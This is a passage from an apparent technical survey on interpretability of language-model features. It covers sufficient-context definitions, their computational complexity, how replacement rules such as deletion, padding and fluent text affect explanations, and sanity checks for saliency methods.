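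$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\Pr_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\Big].$$

Suppose we draw a text at random, then draw another that has the same tokens at the positions in $S$. The score $v(S)$ is the probability that the feature gives the same result on both. Bassan and colleagues call $S$ a global δ-sufficient reason if $v(S) \ge \delta$.

The two-input function shows why averaging helps. The table gives the probability of the same output for each possible input.

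| Inputs | Output | Nothing kept | First input kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Average | | 5/8 | 3/4 |

Keeping the first input lowers the probability for one row but raises it for the other three. Bassan and colleagues prove that the gains are always at least as large as the losses, whatever the model or distribution. If a group of texts has the same tokens at the positions in $S$, keeping one more position with two possible values splits the group into parts with shares $P_0$ and $P_1$. If the feature fires at rates $g_0$ and $g_1$ in these parts, the group's score rises by $2P_0P_1(g_1-g_0)^2$, which is never negative. In this example, the score rises by $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times (\tfrac12)^2 = \tfrac18$, from 5/8 to 3/4.

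The averaged score is therefore monotone, so greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal set. With a fixed dataset, greedy deletion is fast for any model because one can compute the score by comparing all pairs of texts.

Getting close to the smallest set takes two further conditions. The method starts with no positions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Its guarantee requires the inputs to be statistically independent. Each position then contributes at least as much when more of the others are already known, a property called supermodularity. The other condition concerns curvature, written $k$, which compares what a position contributes when added last with what it contributes when added first. The result is larger than the smallest set by a factor of at most

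$$O\left(\frac{1}{1-k} + \ln\frac{v([n])}{\min_i v(\{i\})}\right),$$

where $[n]$ is the set of all positions. The paper defines $k$ as 1 minus the smallest ratio of last to first contribution. Supermodularity makes that ratio at least 1, so the term $1/(1-k)$ could never exceed 1, although the paper treats it as an extra cost. The ratio was probably meant the other way up. Either way, the bound is useful only if every position contributes something on its own. If brackets appear half the time, knowing about one of them says nothing about whether they match. Its first contribution is then zero, and the formula gives no bound.

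Independence is also necessary for supermodularity. The paper gives an example where the output equals the first input, and the second input tends to match the first. Knowing the second input alone raises the score by 0.08, but it adds nothing once the first is known. Neighbouring words in text are also correlated, so the guarantee for smallest sets doesn't cover language. The guarantee for subset-minimal sets doesn't need independence.

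### Does the averaged version suit text?

An averaged explanation is one fixed list of positions used for every text. This makes sense for a loan application, where the third input might always be income, but in text the third token before the pivot could be anything. It could describe the "don't stop" neuron, because the deciding word always comes immediately before "stop". It would work badly for a feature that activates only if "dog" appears somewhere in the context, because "dog" could be at any position, so the list would have to include nearly all of them.

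The score is also unreliable on text because few passages in a dataset of 10,000 will share the same tokens at even five given positions. Most passages then match only themselves, which the formula counts as perfect agreement, so almost any five positions would look sufficient.

Another problem is that features rarely fire. Paulo and colleagues give a rate of under 0.01% for sparse autoencoder latents. At that rate, a latent behaves the same way on two random texts at least 99.98% of the time, nearly always because it fires on neither. The empty set would therefore pass as sufficient with δ = 0.99. A dataset with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts would fix this, and using the presence of words as inputs instead of positions would help with the other problems. The result would then show which words matter to the feature in general, which is useful for writing a label but doesn't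 explain why the feature fired on a particular passage.

For neural networks, single-input explanations are hard to compute and averaged ones easy partly because the two results use different replacement rules. The hardness proof replaces parts of the input being explained with zeros, whereas the averaged algorithm compares only complete texts from the dataset. Under the averaged algorithm's rule, ordinary deletion would also work for a single text from the dataset with δ = 1, because keeping more tokens only leaves fewer texts to compare. The comparison is fair for decision trees, since both results hold for uniformly random inputs.

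### Transformers

Bassan and colleagues note that their hardness results also apply to any architecture that can express a ReLU network, including transformers. Attention adds another difficulty, because a transformer can process texts of any length.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder, in which attention can run in both directions, accepts any text. Checking a strict explanation involves the same kind of question, which is whether any text contains the kept tokens but produces a different output.

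The problem is undecidable for idealised encoders, which have unlimited numerical precision and attend only to the highest-scoring tokens. This means that no algorithm can always answer correctly, however long it runs. The problem remains undecidable if the number of bits of precision grows logarithmically with the text's length.

The problem is decidable for real models because they use a fixed number of bits. But Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can use arbitrary position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the solution can be exponentially long. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a fast algorithm without relying on an unproved assumption.

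These results don't directly apply to a feature with a fixed context length. A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so the problem is decidable, because an algorithm could in principle try them all. That isn't practical, since Gemma-2-2B's 255,994 ordinary tokens give about $10^{54}$ texts of just ten tokens. Sälzer and colleagues also analyse the problem with a maximum length. For classes that include the idealised encoders, it is NP-complete if running time is measured against the maximum length. It is NEXPTIME-complete if running time is measured against the number of digits needed to write that maximum, because a seven-digit number can allow a text of millions of tokens. The NP-complete version is the relevant one for explaining a passage that someone already has.

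### What worst-case results leave open

Hardness proofs show that some networks are difficult to explain, but they use networks built to encode logical puzzles, so trained language models may not be as difficult. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for model properties that better predict difficulty in practice. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* likewise notes that the theorems don't determine how long heuristic methods take, but adds that many such methods still scale poorly.

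Minimal sufficient contexts would be easier to compute if features depended on only a few tokens. With padding, a researcher could then try every small set of tokens. A context of 100 tokens has 5,051 sets of at most two tokens and 166,751 of at most three. Running a model that many times is feasible for a few features, and it finds a smallest padding-sufficient set whenever one has three tokens or fewer. This approach is infeasible if the smallest set has ten tokens.

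Strict sufficiency is hard to check even for small sets, because each set must be checked against every replacement. In practice, the method of La Malfa and colleagues could take about 42 minutes per text, even on very small networks.

### Which requirement makes the problem hard

The table lists the requirements separately, for ReLU networks and a context of $n$ tokens. A "check" means testing one set against all replacements, which is coNP-complete.

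| Explanation wanted | Padding | Any replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Test one given set | 1 run | 1 check |
| Shortest sufficient suffix | at most $n+1$ runs | about $\log_2 n$ checks |
| Set from which no single token can go | at most $n(n+1)/2$ runs | $n$ checks |
| Subset-minimal set | NP-hard | $n$ checks |
| Smallest set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

When removed tokens are replaced with padding, repeated deletion can find a set from which no single token can be removed, using at most 5,050 runs for 100 tokens. Finding a subset-minimal set is NP-hard because it also requires ruling out every joint removal, such as removing both brackets. When removed tokens can be replaced with anything, even testing one set is hard, but finding a subset-minimal set takes only $n$ such tests. Finding the smallest set also requires a hard search over which sets to test.

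Suffix search with one fixed replacement rule avoids all of these difficulties, although later runs take longer because they process more text. If the search deletes the text outside the suffix, trying every suffix of a 1,000-token context requires processing 501,501 tokens. The search can't reuse earlier computations, because adding a token on the left can change the computation at every later position. It is much faster if it stops early. For a feature that needs only the last ten context tokens, it takes 11 runs and processes 66 tokens.

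Binary search reduces the number of runs to about 10 for 1,000 tokens. It tests a suffix of half the length, then tries shorter suffixes if the feature fires and longer ones if it doesn't. It reliably finds the shortest suffix that makes the feature fire only if firing is monotone in length, meaning that once a suffix makes the feature fire, every longer one does too.

The "bark" feature breaks this condition in "After a loud crash near the tree, the dog gave a bark". Counting only words, the feature fires when the suffix reaches "dog", three words back. It stops firing at "tree", five words back, and starts again at "loud", nine words back. Binary search over the 11 context words first tests a suffix of five or six words, where the feature doesn't fire, so it moves on to longer ones. It ends with the nine-word suffix, which is sufficient but not the shortest, since three words are enough.

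Binary search always works for strict sufficiency, because if a suffix is strictly sufficient, every longer suffix is too. Ten checks would be enough to find the shortest such suffix of a 1,000-token text, but each check would have to cover every possible replacement for the earlier text.

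## Which replacement texts an explanation should survive

The same explanation can pass a sufficiency test under one replacement rule and fail it under another. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured this effect for seven language models on four classification tasks. Each explanation kept the 20% of tokens with the highest importance scores. They either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other examples, and counted how often the explanation preserved the prediction better than random sets of tokens of the same size.

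Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the explanation. The two words beat 92% of random sets when deletion reduces the model's input to "gorgeous seductive", but only 68% when swapping changes it to "gorgeous a seductive an".

For attention-based scores, switching between deletion and swapping moved 5 of 28 model-task combinations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama-3.2 when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanations beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under swapping, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, the same model's explanations did better under swapping (91.8% against 71.3%), probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very broken text. Most differences were much smaller, with a median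 of 1.7 percentage points on short texts.

The table lists the main replacement rules for features.

| Replacement | What a pass means | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The feature fires on the kept tokens alone | One run |
| Padding or mask token | It fires when a placeholder fills every other position | One run |
| Any vocabulary item | It fires whatever the other tokens are | A proof covering every possible text |
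| Any point in a ball around each embedding | It fires despite small changes to the model's input | A proof covering a continuous region |
| Text from another model | It usually fires in plausible passages | Many runs of both models |

### Deletion and padding

Deletion can mislead by joining words that were originally apart. For example, the "don't stop" neuron fires on "We can't wait, so don't stop". If we keep only "can't" and the pivot, "stop", the text becomes "can't stop" and the neuron still fires. We would then count "can't" as a sufficient context, although "don't" caused the firing in the original sentence. Suffix search avoids this error because it removes text only from the left end.

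Deletion also changes the positions of the remaining tokens. GPT-2 adds a vector for absolute position to each token's embedding, so cutting 500 tokens from the left changes the input at every remaining position. Llama and Gemma models use the distances between tokens instead. Cutting from the left preserves those distances, but deleting words in the middle shortens the distances between tokens on either side of the cut.

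In both kinds of model, the pivot also ends up closer to the start of the text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that autoencoder latents more often failed to activate when few tokens came before the expected trigger, although most still activated. Vakilian and colleagues blocked attention to the missing tokens, which leaves every position unchanged. Running both tests on the same passages would show how much of a change comes from position.

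Padding also preserves positions, but the model may never have learned what a padding token means. If a feature stops firing, the padding could be the cause rather than the loss of the original words. Basu and Chakraborty didn't use masking for left-to-right models because it gave degenerate outputs.

### Any token, or only nearby ones

Allowing any vocabulary item as a replacement gives the strongest guarantee, but a string of random tokens then counts as much as an ordinary sentence. If one strange string suppresses the feature, the explanation must include more tokens until it rules that string out. La Malfa and colleagues limit the allowed replacements for this reason.

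One limit on the replacements, a ball around each word's embedding, comes from image recognition, where a small change to the input means slightly changing the brightness of some pixels. Words can't be changed gradually like this, so a feature can fail the test on an input that no text could produce.

The ball's radius also strongly affects the result. *VeriX* (2022) notes that at one extreme, no change within the ball can alter the output, and the explanation is empty. At the other, changing any single input can alter the output, so the explanation is the whole input.

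Replacing a word with its nearest neighbours makes the substitutions more realistic, but the result then depends on which words count as near. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on sentiment, which places words with similar sentiment close together. If the neighbourhood is small, an explanation of a positive review might have to survive replacing "great" with "excellent" but not with "terrible".

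### Fluent text from another model

Fluent replacements test a feature on text that could plausibly occur, but the model that generates them can restore the original word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Double Trouble*. They examined input marginalization, which hides one word, uses the language model BERT to propose replacements, and averages a classifier's output over them, weighted by their probability.

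When "stepping" is masked in "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT restores it with probability 0.979. The average over replacements is therefore almost entirely over the original sentence, and "stepping" gets a score near zero however much the classifier relies on it. Likewise, if losing "stepping" reduced a feature's activation from 6.0 to zero, the average reduction would be at most about 0.13. The word could also be left out of a δ-sufficient set with δ = 0.95. Forbidding the original word as a replacement would solve this for single words, but replacing it with close synonyms could still hide what the feature depends on.

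Pham and colleagues also found that explanations score better on tests that use the same replacement rule they do. They compared input marginalization with leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn. In each test, they removed the highest-scoring words first and measured the classifier's remaining confidence, so a lower number is better. The table gives the results for film reviews.

| How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
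|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| BERT replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each method scores best when the test replaces words the same way the method does. On four other measures, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better. Deleting one word barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so fluent replacements could not help much. LIME hides about half the words at a time, and BERT replacements improved its results on tests that retrained the classifier, but not its agreement with human annotations. A short sufficient context leaves out most of a passage, so the LIME result is more relevant here.

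### The argument against unnatural inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that unnatural replacements mislead people about what a model has learned. People expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to use its inputs as evidence. But on inputs unlike anything in its training data, the model's output depends largely on its random starting weights and on its prior, meaning the assumptions built in by its design and training settings. An explanation based on such outputs therefore partly reflects the starting weights and the prior.

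Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. The explanation method replaces the word with BERT's mask token and compares the outputs. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose the model rates "good" as 95% likely to be positive. If it happens to rate the mask at 50%, "good" gets an importance of 0.45. If a model trained from a different random start also rates "good" at 95% but rates the mask at 90%, the importance is 0.05.

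Hase and colleagues don't dispute that replacing the tokens caused the change in output. A proof of strict sufficiency is therefore still true of the model, even if it covers unnatural text. They object to what readers will conclude from it.

One study compared five rules for replacing tokens: blocking attention, using mask tokens, deletion, setting embeddings to zero, and averaging over fluent replacements. The researchers trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two tasks, film-review sentiment and relations between sentences. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy, treating a larger loss as a sign that the input was more foreign to the model.

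The two best rules were blocking attention and using mask tokens. The better of the two had a largest lead over the third-best rule of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews. Fluent replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

These results have two limits as evidence about features in GPT-style models. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict masked words, so mask tokens were familiar inputs, while padding may not be a familiar input for a left-to-right model. Accuracy is also an unfair measure of fluent replacement text, because that text adds evidence of its own. If "terrible" replaces a missing word, a negative prediction can be a sensible response to the natural sentence that results.

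Hase and colleagues prefer to solve this by training the model on incomplete texts. They added a copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between rules, but reduced accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average.

Retraining also made short explanations harder to find on the sentence-relations task. A random search found sets of words that on average preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence, but the best sets for retrained models lost 15.4 points. The difference was small on the other datasets in the main comparison. Hase and colleagues suggest that unnatural inputs make it easier to find subsets that push a model's confidence to an extreme. A search for padding-sufficient contexts could exploit the same weakness.

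Retraining is a poor solution for features because it could change the feature being explained. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar objection to F-Fidelity, which also fine-tunes a model on altered inputs. They argue that an audit of a deployed model should test that model unchanged.

### Sufficiency on realistic text only

An alternative that leaves the model unchanged is to ignore unrealistic texts when checking an explanation. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, add a detector $\pi$ that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. For a feature, a set $S$ is then sufficient if, for every text $z$,

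$$\pi(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; a(x_S; z_{\bar S}) \ge \tau.$$

If the detector rejects a strange string, that single string can no longer make the explanation larger. The definition is still monotone, so one pass of the deletion algorithm still finds a subset-minimal set.

Amir and colleagues show that the detector can make explanations much harder to compute. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient set of a given size exists.

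| Model to explain | All inputs | Realistic inputs, with a neural network as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decision diagram | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For example, if a classifier outputs "yes" only for the original input, then any other input that has the kept values and is accepted by the detector is a counterexample. Checking an explanation of even this trivial classifier therefore means finding out whether the detector accepts any other input with those values.

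For a feature in a neural network, restricting replacements to realistic texts doesn't change the complexity class, because the problem was already Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Amir and colleagues also show that a neural network can incorporate a detector that is itself a neural network. For example, one could build a network that outputs "yes" if the feature fires or the text is unrealistic. Strict sufficiency for this network is the same as realistic sufficiency for the feature, so existing verification methods would apply, though to a larger network.

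The main practical problem is getting a good detector. Amir and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and treat $\pi$ as an approximation. Explanations become longer than necessary if the detector accepts nonsense, and the guarantee doesn't cover any real text it rejects.

An explanation that perfectly predicts when a feature fires on realistic text can still be an incomplete account of how the feature works. For the "bark" feature, suppose "tree" never appears without "loud" in realistic text. Then "dog" alone is sufficient, and the explanation leaves out that "tree" can suppress the feature.

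### Small triggers in unrelated text

Moving a suspected trigger into unrelated text tests whether the original context mattered. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applied this test to latents that seemed to detect reasoning. The researchers compared 64-token extracts of step-by-step reasoning with 64-token extracts of ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two.

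Next, they found the tokens on which each latent was most active. They put three of these tokens at the front of the web text, spread them through it, or replaced random words with them. They also tried inserting two- and three-token phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. For each latent, they recorded the largest effect of any strategy on its peak activation.

In the 14 main combinations, insertion significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Effects were large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23% to 66% of latents. In two Gemma-2 models, 43% to 56% of latents responded, but no more than 8% did so strongly.

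A significant rise in a feature's average activation is weaker evidence than the feature firing in each text. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the mean of 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

In the same layer, putting the tokens at the front was the most effective strategy for 69.7% of latents. The web text then comes after the tokens, so it can't affect the latent's activation on them. Much like deletion, this strategy tests the tokens with no earlier context. It may also benefit from their position at the start. Spreading the tokens through the text is a better test of whether they activate the latent after unrelated words.

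The researchers then tried to find counterexamples for latents that hadn't responded to insertion, testing up to 20 per combination. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent detected and wrote two kinds of test text:

- non-reasoning text containing the proposed pattern, which counted as a counterexample if the activation exceeded half the latent's maximum on the reasoning samples;
- paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning passages, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

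The process ran for up to ten rounds, or until it had produced three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 latents met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

For these latents, a superficial-looking explanation such as "Let's break down" may be more accurate than a label such as "reasoning". The results don't rule out reasoning features in general, because the researchers looked only at individual latents that they had selected by comparing activations. Information about reasoning could be spread across many latents.

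### Similar texts on which a feature fails

A trigger that works in one passage may fail in another that looks equivalent. Tian and colleagues measured a latent's sensitivity, meaning how often it activates on new text similar to passages that already activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 activating passages, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They gave GPT-4.1-mini these passages without a label and had it write ten similar texts, then recorded the share that activated the latent at all.

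They tested an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well, but among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million.

Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain most of the failures. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the generated texts that hadn't activated their latent to be indistinguishable from its real activating passages, compared with 83% of the real passages themselves. Of eight highly interpretable latents with zero sensitivity, three may have failed because the generated texts began with the expected trigger.

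These results probably understate the problem because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that activated on at least 90% of their own shortened passages. This excluded 51% of latents in the smallest of these autoencoders and 79% in the largest. For many latents, ten preceding tokens were often not enough to reproduce the activation.

Low sensitivity shows that one can't safely generalise from a sufficient context to other text that seems to mean the same thing. A label-writer who turns "Let's break down" into "phrases that introduce an explanation" has made a new claim, which needs its own test. Low sensitivity doesn't refute a claim that particular tokens are sufficient, because the new texts didn't have to contain those tokens.

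### Choosing a rule for a purpose

If a label is meant to predict when a feature fires on ordinary text, the replacements should also come from ordinary text. One could compare replacement rules by using each to find explanations for the same features, then having the same model write labels from those explanations. The best rule is the one whose labels most accurately predict firing on new passages, including near misses such as "bus stop".

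Someone trying to evade a safety monitor can write strange text, so a guarantee limited to realistic text isn't enough. The replacement set should include everything the attacker can write, but text the attacker can't change, such as the developer's instructions to the model, can stay fixed.

Replacement texts that break the correlations found in realistic text are more useful to a researcher studying how a feature works. Testing "tree" without "loud" is worthwhile even if that combination never occurs, because it shows that "tree" suppresses the feature.

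When there are too many features to do any of this, a researcher can run two tests that take little compute, such as deletion and blocked attention. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. Features with a large gap most need further testing.

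## What sanity checks show about saliency

A saliency method can highlight plausible parts of an input without reflecting what the model has learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, will trace the outline of a bird in a photograph without using a model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency methods produce pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's, and they proposed two tests of whether a method's scores depend on the model's training.

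### Randomising weights and labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the scores for the same input. Adebayo and colleagues started with the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random, comparing the new scores with the originals at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own. If the scores barely change, they can't depend much on the weights.

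The label test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn. If a saliency method produces similar saliency scores for this network and one trained on the true labels, the method isn't explaining the relationship between images and labels.

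The researchers tested Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity by the rank correlation between pixel scores, by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, and by comparing edge directions.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
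|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Scores changed | Scores changed |
| GradCAM | Scores changed | Scores changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit still stood out |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the outline remained | Signs changed, but the outline remained |

GradCAM scores regions of an image using gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the outputs of these two methods, also failed the sanity checks.

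The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. On Inception, the rank correlation stayed high for absolute values, but with signs kept it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Sundararajan and Taly made this point in 2018 to defend integrated gradients. The signed comparison is more relevant for features, because the sign distinguishes words that support a feature from words that suppress it.

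### Why text gives different results

Gradient times input preserves an image's outline because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Background pixels in a digit image are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are.

This problem affects text scores less. A token's score is a sum over the hundreds of dimensions in its embedding. With random weights, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so little of the input's structure survives.

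In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) took a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews and randomised its layers from the top down, with ten random draws per layer. The median similarity between the original and new integrated-gradient scores was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. On Inception, by contrast, dropping the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM. Training the text classifier on shuffled labels also changed its scores.

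This small experiment used one text classifier and measured similarity for one sentence, then for a sample of ten. It still suggests that the best-known evidence against integrated gradients applies mainly to images.

### How the tests can mislead

A method can fail the weight test because of the test images. The digit is the only object in a digit image, so a correct map should highlight it, but a random network's map may highlight it too. Similar maps from the trained and random networks therefore don't prove that the method is insensitive to the model.

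*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) avoided this by using tasks where only part of the image matters. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the type of shape. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

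The evidence consists mostly of example images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the weight test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, not that guided backpropagation is reliable. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly argues that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

Binder and colleagues found two further problems. One is that noisy maps score well on the test. SSIM includes the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average if the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that returned new random numbers every time would get a nearly perfect result while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

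The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If a pixel has no effect on the lower layers' output, no change above them can make the final output depend on it, so an accurate method must keep giving it a score of zero. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two positive inputs, one ten times as large as the other, and both get random weights. When the larger input's contribution is positive, the chance that the smaller input's contribution matches or exceeds it is about 3%.

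Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a good explanation should barely change. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and MLP layer, so a test that randomises a single layer could be misleading for them too.

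These problems can reverse the ranking of methods. Binder and colleagues replaced the regions each method scored highest in 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far three networks' predictions fell. Guided backpropagation was substantially better at finding influential regions than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients, though all three do better on the weight test.

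They recommend using the weight test only to check whether a method depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest repairing the test by comparing scores only for inputs that the lower layers respond to, or by leaving out the part of the explanation that goes through skip connections. They acknowledge that both repairs are hard to define in a way that works for every architecture.

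### Randomisation tests for features

The tests need changes before they can be used on features. Language models and sparse autoencoders train without labels, so the label test has no direct equivalent. Randomising layers above a feature doesn't affect the feature, so the weight test has to start at the feature's own layer and work down.

A sparse latent may also stop firing once the weights below it are random. Its gradient is then zero, so every token's score changes to zero for a trivial reason. Using the gradient of the latent's value before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero would avoid this.

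Published evidence on features is limited, and the two most relevant studies tested the features or their labels, not token scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia models with autoencoders for versions with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by how well they identified activating text. The scores were similar for trained and random models, so a high label score doesn't establish that a latent represents something the language model learned.

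*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer difference using a different method, which looks for features directly in a model's internal numbers. None of 175 features reached the cut-off in random versions of Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in a random version of Mistral. An unsupervised search of the three random models found only one candidate, which responded to unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The random models still scored above chance, which the paper attributes to similar token embeddings staying similar after passing through random layers. The same effect might help explain the high label scores in the other study, since a latent that responds to a few similar tokens is easy to label.

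### Why passing isn't evidence of sufficiency

Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, suppose a method's ranking is reversed, so that it keeps the tokens the original scored lowest. The reversed method passes the weight test whenever the original does, because reversing two rankings leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

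A method can also fail the test and still find sufficient contexts. A rule that always keeps the last 96 tokens fails because it ignores the weights, so its output never changes when they do. Yet in the tests of Vakilian and colleagues, 96 tokens were usually enough to preserve a confident, correct prediction, though the rule can't identify the cases where they aren't.

Running the model on the selected tokens, with padding in place of the rest, answers the question directly, whatever method produced the selection.

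### True explanations that look senseless

A selection of words can pass this test and still make no sense to a person. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found many such cases with a procedure called input reduction. It scores each word by gradient times input, deletes the word with the lowest score, and repeats until the next deletion would change the model's prediction. The researchers also kept several candidate deletions at each step to find shorter inputs.

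Feng and colleagues gave a model a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" They then shortened the question but left the passage intact. When only the word "did" remained, the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The average reduced input was 2.3 words long for questions about passages, 1.5 for judgements about how two sentences relate, and 2.3 for questions about images. The models' predictions didn't change, but people often could no longer answer correctly. The table shows human accuracy on 200 sampled examples per task, all of which the model had answered correctly.

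| Task | Original input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a passage (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Second sentence follows from the first | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Second sentence contradicts the first | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Question about an image | 76.1% | 40.6% |

On most tasks, people chose the reduced input over a random selection of the same number of words about half the time.

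The reduced inputs are sufficient under deletion, because the procedure keeps only deletions that preserve the prediction. Their random appearance is therefore not evidence that they are false explanations. They might reveal a real weakness in the model. For example, one passage described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. The procedure first removed "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the model still gave the Broncos' location, so it may have been ignoring the team's name.

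Alternatively, the model may react oddly to broken sentences, as Hase and colleagues argue about unnatural inputs in general. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still gave the Broncos' location, its answer would not depend on the name even in a normal question.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about nonsense. After they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. For explaining an existing feature, this fine-tuning has the same drawback as the retraining Hase and colleagues propose.

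The experiments also showed that importance scores can be unstable. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?", leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word, but ranked it as the least important after one unimportant word was deleted. The scores describe the effect of changing the full text, so they may not apply once other words are missing, as happens in saliency truncation.

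### What complete and linear scores can't determine

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit on what we can learn from scores. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

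The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class and that the baseline isn't confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the first assumption. The proof uses continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

The problem already appears with a single input. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and the functions

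$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x).$$

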